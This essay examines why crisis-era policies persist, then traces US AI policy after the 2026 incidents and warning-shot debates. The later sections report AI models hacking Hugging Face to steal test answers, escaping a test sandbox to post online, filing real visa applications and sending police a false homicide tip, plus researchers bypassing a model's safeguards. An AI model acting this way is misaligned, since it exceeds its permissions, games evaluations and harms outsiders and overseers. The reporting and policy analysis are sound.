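Large majorities may have a similar effect. Congress passed both the 1962 drug law and the Oil Pollution Act unanimously, whereas Freitas-Groff studied close votes. In a simulation, he found that policies with more than 55 per cent support had about 25 per cent less persistence at 100 years, because they would often have passed eventually. This assumes that people still support the policy after the crisis. If they support it only while they are frightened, g is close to zero in ordinary times, and passing the policy during the crisis could make a difference for a very long time, provided that it isn't repealed when the fear fades.

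The same reasoning applies to campaigns. Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a new proposal makes about 50 per cent more difference than changing the outcome of a vote on one already on the ballot. If other advocates would have kept trying, the counterfactual includes their later attempts.

### Increasing returns

Political scientists more often explain lasting policies by the policies' own effects. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) is the standard account. A process has increasing returns if each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than the alternatives. Pierson took the conditions for this from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that others will continue in the same direction.

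His illustration is an urn containing one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at almost any value. The expected final share is two-thirds if the first ball drawn is red and one-third if it is black. By the time the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw changes the expected final share by only about one percentage point. The effect of the first draw on the expected share never decays, unlike the effect of a policy in the model with constant rates.

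Pierson argued that politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are. A firm that makes a bad choice may lose customers to a competitor, but government programmes rarely have competitors, and it can be hard to tell whether they are working. Politicians who expect to leave office soon have little reason to accept the immediate drawbacks of a change whose benefits will take twenty years to arrive. Those in power can also change the rules in their own favour, and constitutions are designed to make many arrangements hard to undo.

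Pierson's argument fits large public pension schemes well, because workers plan around promised benefits and a government that switched to private accounts would have to pay for both systems during the change. But Freitas-Groff's evidence doesn't support it as a general explanation. He found no sign that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built up support over time. Many of the measures in his sample probably didn't require anyone to invest much, so Pierson could be right about pensions while neglect explains most of the persistence of other policies.

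### What happens to reforms after enactment

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) starts from the fact that groups that lose a vote in Congress can still go to court, lobby the agency that writes the detailed rules, or wait for a friendlier majority. The book argues that a reform lasts when it gives businesses and individuals reasons to make investments that depend on it, and when it weakens its opponents' position.

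Airline deregulation was hard to reverse. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new carriers entered the market, and Congress closed the agency that had set fares, which would have been the obvious place to restore the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was easier to undo. It lowered tax rates and closed loopholes, but the benefit was spread thinly across millions of taxpayers. The congressional committees that had granted the old tax breaks remained in charge of tax law, and Congress granted new ones over the following years.

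Most new federal programmes survive their first decade, but many change substantially. Christopher Berry and William Howell examined 2,059 programmes that the US government set up between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 1 per cent chance of ending and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of either ending or changing substantially. Over the decade, that adds up to about a 10 per cent chance of ending, and between a third and two-fifths of either ending or changing substantially. After about ten years programmes became much safer, in part because interest groups and officials had had time to organise around them. These figures describe only h, and do not show how many of the programmes Congress would have created later anyway.

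Partisan support also affects how long a law lasts. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik cited Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's finding that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only the majority party supported than one that half of each party supported, even if the vote totals were similar. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, which presents their data on major repeals from 1877 to 2012, adds that repeals increase when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. However, a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, reports that Congress amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government, perhaps because such compromises leave both sides wanting further changes.

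The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Barack Obama's health reform, passed without a Republican vote and later lost several important parts. Congress repealed a tax on expensive health plans before it took effect, abolished a cost-cutting board that had never had any members, and reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Economists who helped design the law had considered some of these provisions essential for controlling costs. The expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, lasted much better, with support from hospitals, insurers and many state governors.

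Scheffler (2024) calls the lost provisions "ghosts" and traces them partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a bill pass make the law easier to dismantle. In a possible example from Patashnik's interview, several of the act's main benefits started three or four years after it passed. The delay held down the act's official ten-year cost, but people noticed cancelled insurance plans well before they received these benefits. A crisis makes such tradeoffs tempting because everyone is in a hurry and supporters can tell themselves they will fix the details later.

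### The partial rollback of Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Obama signed in July 2010 after the global financial crisis, shows that a crisis law can survive but lose some of its force. It created a consumer protection agency, moved much derivatives trading into clearing houses, and restricted banks from trading on their own account (the Volcker rule). Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically came under stricter supervision. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the final bill.

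In 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, the House passed a bill that would have dismantled much of the act, but the Senate never took it up. In May 2018 Congress passed a narrower law, with the votes of 33 House Democrats and 17 members of the Senate Democratic caucus. It raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter supervision to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. It also exempted most small banks from the Volcker rule and relaxed some mortgage rules for them.

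The largest banks got relatively little from this law, and some had reasons not to want full repeal. Romano (*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, 2024) points out that they had already paid to comply, and that compliance costs burden small firms more and discourage new ones. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who described burdensome regulation as "a bit of a moat around our business". Smaller banks lacked this protection, and members of both parties had small banks in their districts.

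Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Under the original threshold, it would have automatically faced stricter rules. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, but it also said that the looser rules adopted after 2018 and a less assertive style of supervision had made it harder to deal with the bank's problems. It is still unclear whether the old rules would have prevented the failure, because the bank's main problem was losses on long-term bonds as interest rates rose.

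In 2025 Congress left the consumer agency in place but weakened it by cutting nearly in half the maximum funding it could draw from the Federal Reserve. A researcher who recorded only whether Dodd-Frank was still in force would see no change in 2018 or 2025. To measure how much difference the act still makes, one would have to check how strict each provision is and who is enforcing it.

### Critical junctures

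Theories of critical junctures are meant to explain why decisions made in a few months can have effects for decades. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen define a juncture as a period when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period must also be short compared with the effects that follow. For example, if six months of decisions shape the next fifty years, the effects last a hundred times as long as the juncture.

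Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture does not require change. A government may have a real choice, come close to a new arrangement and then restore the old one. They call these cases near misses and want historians to study them too. They also advise reconstructing the options that decision-makers seriously considered at the time and asking what would have followed from each. This is the same counterfactual question as in the decay model, but they study it through documents about one case instead of averages over hundreds.

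Hillel Soifer's *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (2012) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the old constraints, from productive conditions, which determine the new outcome. A critical juncture needs both. In the American drug law of 1962, public alarm about thalidomide was the permissive condition, while Kefauver's existing bill and the FDA's drafting were productive conditions. If constraints loosen without any productive conditions, the result is a missed opportunity. Productive conditions may still bring small changes while the old constraints hold.

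The juncture ends when the permissive conditions do. In terms of the model, h and g are high for a short time and then fall, which would also produce the flat curve that Freitas-Groff found. Soifer adds that something has to keep reproducing the outcome after the constraints return. This could be the interests and investments that Pierson and Patashnik describe, but public alarm can't sustain the outcome for long.

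Critical-juncture theory has the same weakness as many case studies of policy windows. Researchers usually choose a juncture because they already know that its effects lasted. Freitas-Groff's sample, however, includes many ordinary ballot measures that no historian would call a critical juncture, and narrowly passing one still made a large difference a century later. Long-lasting effects are therefore weak evidence that a policy was adopted at an exceptional time.

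### Crisis laws compared with ordinary laws

No published study appears to compare how long crisis laws and ordinary laws stay in force, or how long each kind makes a difference. The closest studies compare what the laws contain and how they pass.

Romano used a federal regulator's list of important American banking laws. Twenty-five of them met her criteria, and ten of these passed during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. She estimates that from 1927 to 2010, the odds of Congress passing an important banking law in a given year were nearly four times as high in those periods as at other times. The crisis laws were more complex and contained more regulatory restrictions than the other fifteen, and more regulation followed them, though one of the three crises had a much smaller effect than the others.

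She argues that such laws are hard to remove because American bills can fail at many stages and legislators prefer to move on to new subjects. Those reasons apply to ordinary laws too, and she did not test whether crisis laws last longer. It would be hard to settle the question with her list, because the regulator chose the laws in hindsight for their importance, so laws that soon disappeared may be missing.

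*Patterns of Lawmaking* (Laer, 2017) examined a much larger set of 11,584 laws that Congress passed over more than four decades. Laws passed in crises were longer than others and took less time to enact. Long laws written in a hurry might need more correction, or they might be harder to undo, but we can't tell which from their speed and length alone.

Freitas-Groff's method could in principle answer the question. A researcher would mark which close votes followed a disaster and check whether the gap between measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed shrank faster for these votes than for the rest. Finding enough of these votes would be difficult, because crisis laws often pass by wide margins, leaving few narrow failures for comparison. A researcher might start with safety measures that different American states put to a vote after the same disaster.

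## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed in policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) had already drawn one burst of political attention, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, gained duties for developers of general-purpose models before it became law in 2024. Governments did not agree on binding international limits for the most advanced models. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration at a British summit in 2023, but it required very little of them, and a Council of Europe treaty of 2024 mainly concerns human rights. In Congress, a bill to give the American institute a basis in law had stalled by the end of 2024, despite support from both parties and from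 industry. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, saw such bills as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation.

### The June order and the export controls

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House prepared an executive order in response, postponed it abruptly in late May, and issued a nearly identical one on 2 June.

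The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether the framework covered it. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order adds that nothing in its section on the framework authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models.

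On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department put export controls on both, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

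The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the technique exposed only routine defensive work that several weaker models available at the time could also do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but it named the models so that others could check the claim.

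The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, though Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and quick reports of serious misuse. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. The government may also have lifted the controls because it had got the concessions it wanted.

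OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Officials were responding to what the models could do and to a flaw in one model's safeguards, and no accident had preceded any of these steps. The withdrawal of two products already on the market was probably the most forceful step the US government took against an AI company in 2026, and it came before the year's best-known incident.

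### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported an intrusion into its systems and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken in during one of its own tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI also promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). On 20 July it had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped from a closed test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

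People who work on AI risk would call the breach a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger visible to the public and governments. It was also close to a focusing event, but it did far less harm than a shipwreck or an oil spill, so people could more easily disagree about what it meant.

That disagreement began at once. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who thought the breach proved that no single company working in secret could make AI safe. He wanted every defender to have broad access to AI. OpenAI also argued that powerful models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers did. Both wanted defenders to use such models more widely, which is a very different remedy from restricting them.

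On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, some members of Congress unveiled a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The idea predated the disclosure. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

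### September in Congress

OpenAI published its own investigation of the breach in late August, with many details blacked out. In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, including one who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry that week through a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. In his letter, he also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

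*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The negotiators were Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cited unnamed people close to the talks, who said the Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive.

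The resignation seems to have moved senators more than the break-in, which they had known about for seven weeks. One explanation is that the breach could still pass for one company's mistake, whereas a researcher who gives up a job to issue a warning is harder to dismiss as self-interested. But the proposal predated the resignation. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had already got through a committee in the previous Congress. The effect of the resignation is also hard to separate from that of the breach, because OpenAI's report had put the breach back in the news less than two weeks earlier.

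There was no shortage of other bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens in the two chambers by 14 September. The main ones with support from both parties differed a good deal:

- Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks that included loss of control. They had introduced their bill in 2025.
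- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted powerful models to have a kill switch and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns.
- Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wanted large developers to publish how they dealt with catastrophic risks. Their bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

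On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked the Senate for more than any of this (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and called for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further.

House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump were unwilling to act. Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would lose the country its lead over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, adding that the government already had tremendous power over these companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also describes Republican senators who were interested but doubted there was time, and reports that the party's senators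 did not discuss the subject in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

Solender (2026) noted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the parties now cooperate most often during crises, but that the House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the midterm elections. Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a bill for a kill switch that companies would control instead of the government. He thought anything more ambitious was impossible before the elections and probably in the session after them.

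Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stopped by 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and less than three weeks after the first report of momentum. Cruz and Klobuchar still had no agreed text, and Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill until after the elections.

### The White House acts alone

In early October, three weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump unveiled a White House task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Soon afterward, Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its models. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model used the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed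 none of them. In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and Anthropic did not detect this until late September.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed. The task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for such reports. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance covers near misses, and it counts a model's breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if it affects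 nobody outside the company.

By early December the task force had gone further and told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. On 19 November, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published the outline of a House bill on AI safety (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed within two weeks.

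As of 4 December, Congress had enacted none of the three major proposals for regulating advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. These two bills rely on independent organisations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

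The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Only one Republican backs the act, and none backs either of the other two. Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER bill with Trahan, had not formally joined the new version.

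### Problems, proposals and politics

Of Kingdon's three streams, the incidents most visibly changed the problem stream, or how people understood the problem. In the spring, officials worried mainly that people would use AI to hack. The July disclosure drew attention to models that act without instructions, and by September senators were citing estimates of the risk of human extinction. These problems need different remedies. The framework in the June order covers checks made shortly before a model's release, so it would not obviously have prevented a break-in that happened while a developer was still testing. The October guidance and the SAFE AI Act both cover that earlier stage.

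Several incidents in a row also kept the subject in the news, much as repeated oil spills did after the Exxon Valdez. But Johnson and Trump never accepted Hawley's account of the problem, and people who thought the breach was serious could still blame one careless company instead of the way the whole industry works.

Several proposals were ready before the breach. Trahan and Obernolte's draft was public on 4 June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That draft would have suspended state laws for three years and mainly required developers to provide information. None of the three leading proposals in December overrides stronger state laws, and each would let the government stop a release. As with the lifeboat rules, stricter versions gained ground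 after the event. However, the Board of Trade could write the new lifeboat rules itself in 1912, whereas nobody has yet adopted the December proposals.

Having so many proposals was partly a disadvantage. In September, legislators who wanted to act disagreed about whether a company or the government should control a kill switch, which department should run the tests, and what should happen to state laws. Roll Call found that no bill had enough support to move. Such disagreement is a common reason policy windows close, and better drafting before the summer might have helped.

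The politics were the weakest part. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, the speaker controlled what reached the House floor, and the president was openly hostile. Still, Cruz, who had helped stop the AI bills of 2024, was now negotiating a safety bill and said the delay frustrated him. A poll commissioned by Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' publication, also found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down.

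### Closed window or second window?

On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". A month later, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the policy window felt "wide open". They could both be right, because Everett and Gold were asking whether Congress would pass a law before November, while Hashim was asking what kind of law it might consider. In Herweg and colleagues' terms, the agenda window stayed open all autumn, but the decision window had not opened.

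The main reason to think the opportunity has passed is that Congress stalled. Attention peaked in mid-September, and lawmakers went home. The pattern resembles what happens in state legislatures after mass shootings, when legislators introduce many more bills but there is little sign that they pass more gun restrictions.

There is reason to doubt that the window had closed by 4 December. That was less than five months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Congress took seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. The strongest bills also appeared after that date, and a change of majority is one of the standard ways a political window opens. Lieu had already proposed that Democrats set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Maria Cantwell, who wants strong federal standards and independent testing, would normally become chair of the Senate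 Commerce Committee, where Cruz's bill had stalled.

The elections therefore probably opened another agenda window, but it is much less clear that they made a law more likely. A bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump's position is not entirely predictable, since he promised to keep government out of the industry's way and then withdrew two products from the market. He might be more receptive to a bill he could present as confirming his own authority than to one that looked like a rebuke.

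Lawmakers could also pass a weak law that blocks stronger rules for years. Hashim raised this concern about a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. He thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared it would "slam" the policy window shut. Anthropic had said in June that rules for AI releases should be in "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers, so the dispute is partly about what counts as strong.

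The incidents plausibly explain why the later proposals were stricter and why they covered what happens inside companies before a release. They are a less plausible explanation for the policy activity as a whole, because the elections would have taken place anyway, the main federal action began in June, and some of the bills were a year or more old.

### What rests on statute

Almost everything the US government did about advanced AI in 2026 came from the executive branch. The table shows how much of it a president could undo without Congress.

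| Measure | Legal basis | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| June order and voluntary framework | Presidential authority; the order cites no AI statute | A new order |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Export powers that Congress made permanent in 2018 | The government lifted these controls on 30 June but kept the powers |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A request to OpenAI | The administration cleared the launch on 8 July |
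| Task force's demands for disclosure and audits | No new statute | The president's decision |
| October guidance on incidents | Voluntary | Agencies withdraw it or developers ignore it |
| Anthropic's promises of early access and testing | The company's commitment | The company's decision |

The export powers are the most durable item. For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, they depended on a declared national emergency, because the older export law had lapsed. Congress then put them in a permanent statute. It is less clear whether that statute covers withdrawing a commercial AI model from foreign nationals inside the United States. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the June controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

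The rest could disappear as quickly as President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The American safety institute had no statute behind it either, but it survived the same change of president under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and helped test Fable 5's safeguards in June. An office that is useful to a new administration is more likely to survive than an order closely associated with the previous president.

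Some firmer rules exist outside Washington. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The 2026 incidents came too late to explain the law, but they may have made it harder for Congress to override.

### Has a licensing system formed?

Several writers argue that the voluntary measures already amount to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this argument most fully. It argues that the government now decides which standards a new model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it, even though no single step created a licence. After the action against Anthropic, a request to delay a launch carried an implied threat. OpenAI accepted such a request two weeks later and then waited for clearance.

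The argument is not confined to think tanks close to the Democrats, such as the Center for American Progress. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, published *What Should Be Done* (2026). The post says events had confirmed its author's view, expressed when Trump signed the order, that it was an involuntary approval system. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), reasoning that the treatment of OpenAI showed Anthropic was not a special case. In December Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing rules as in effect formalising the administration's current approach.

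An article in Just Security, an online law journal, takes a contrary view of the order. It points out that the administration could not lawfully impose compulsory licensing without a statute, and predicts that the courts would quickly block an attempt. This is a good argument about the text, but a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has little reason to sue over a two-week delay, so the practice could continue for a long time without a legal test.

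There is still fairly little public evidence of a system, as opposed to two interventions within a month. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer would be penalized for refusing to take part.

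Much of the objection is to the secrecy. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. He fears that a president with unpublished rules could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one, and the administration had been in a separate legal fight with Anthropic since February. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Hawley, a Republican, made a milder case for legislation in September. He welcomed the administration's informal testing of models but wanted a law so that it would continue.

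## Whether a worse AI incident would produce lasting safeguards

The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and by early December Congress had passed no law in response. Many people who work on AI risk expect something worse eventually. They disagree about whether it would lead to lasting safeguards and whether governments will act without a disaster.

### Four views of a warning shot

According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the head of a leading AI company privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell explains that a chief executive who held back a product until the company could control it would soon lose the job, so only governments can stop everyone at once. On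 this view, legislators have not acted because the danger is abstract, and a visible disaster would make it concrete. Past disasters give this view some support. Governments agreed on two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, and the Exxon Valdez spill ended more than a decade of deadlock over liability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but they doubt that a disaster would bring this about. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to stop it. Any disaster that people survive will therefore almost certainly involve a weaker system, and AI companies can present it as a reason to go faster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon,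 companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious, and researchers still debate whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. Yet in August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that politicians who already wanted a ban could use a minor AI disaster to get one, much as the Bush administration used the 2001 attacks to justify invading Iraq.

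Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that people recognise a warning only if they already have some idea what it would mean. If an AI in charge of life-support machines let several thousand intensive-care patients die, the news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and some families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The campaigners think ChatGPT had a much more immediate effect because nearly everyone had believed that computers could not talk like that.

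Others argue that lasting safeguards don't require a disaster. On this view, politicians could wait for a shipwreck or an oil spill before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but a superintelligence could kill them too, and once they understood this, self-interest would be enough to make them act. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students who grasp the argument for extinction risk first ask why anyone is still building the technology. Concern can also grow without a catastrophe. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years.

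People who hold this last view compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. The comparison also weakens their case, because once the American government understood what an atomic bomb could do, it built one for fear that Germany would do so first. After the war, both superpowers said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but never agreed on the terms.

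The disagreement is partly about what is stopping governments from adopting lasting safeguards. If they are not paying attention, a disaster would help, and so might a good argument. If people interpret events to suit what they already believe or want, a disaster would help only those who had prepared an interpretation. And if governments understand the danger but fear falling behind a rival, attention and understanding may not be enough.

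### Establishing the cause

OpenAI identified its own models as the cause of the Hugging Face breach five days after the victim reported it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The models had been trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking, according to Fortune (2026). Companies are under less pressure to report incidents that harm no outsiders, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks the known cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg" (CNAS, 2026).

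A pandemic is among the disasters people most often imagine as a warning shot, but its cause would be much harder to establish. A virus designed with help from AI might look no different from a natural one. The company whose model was used might be able to provide evidence, but only if it had kept the conversations and was willing to share them. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts, or use a downloaded model that no company monitors.

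Even if everyone agrees that an AI caused a disaster, they may not know why it did so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the fire to probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside the model.

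The lack of an explanation for a failure is a serious problem for engineers, but legislators can often act without one. Congress tightened drug testing in 1962 although nobody knew how thalidomide damaged embryos. A law can require a developer to show that a product is safe even if nobody fully understands the last failure.

### Who is harmed and who is responsible

Whether there is a company to blame also matters. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, while the makers of image generators showed no comparable restraint as deepfakes spread. The paper explains that regulators and the press can pressure a car company but not thousands of anonymous users. These cases are more persuasive than the paper's statistics. Measured risk fell after four of the nine events that the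 researchers expected to raise it, which could reflect quick responses or just a noisy measure.

In July there was a company to blame, but the victim was another AI company, a very different advocate from the people who spoke up for oil-soaked birds and children with missing limbs. An article in Lawfare points out that neither company called for regulation, and that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cyber defence. The article also describes OpenAI's apology as an advertisement for how capable its models were.

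Many more people have a direct stake in data centres. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of Americans opposed to a new data centre in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between spring and summer 2026, while views on regulating AI hardly changed. An incident that cut off a town's water or emptied people's bank accounts would also give those affected a strong reason to organise. But they might want compensation or better bank security, and have no view on how companies should test their most advanced models.

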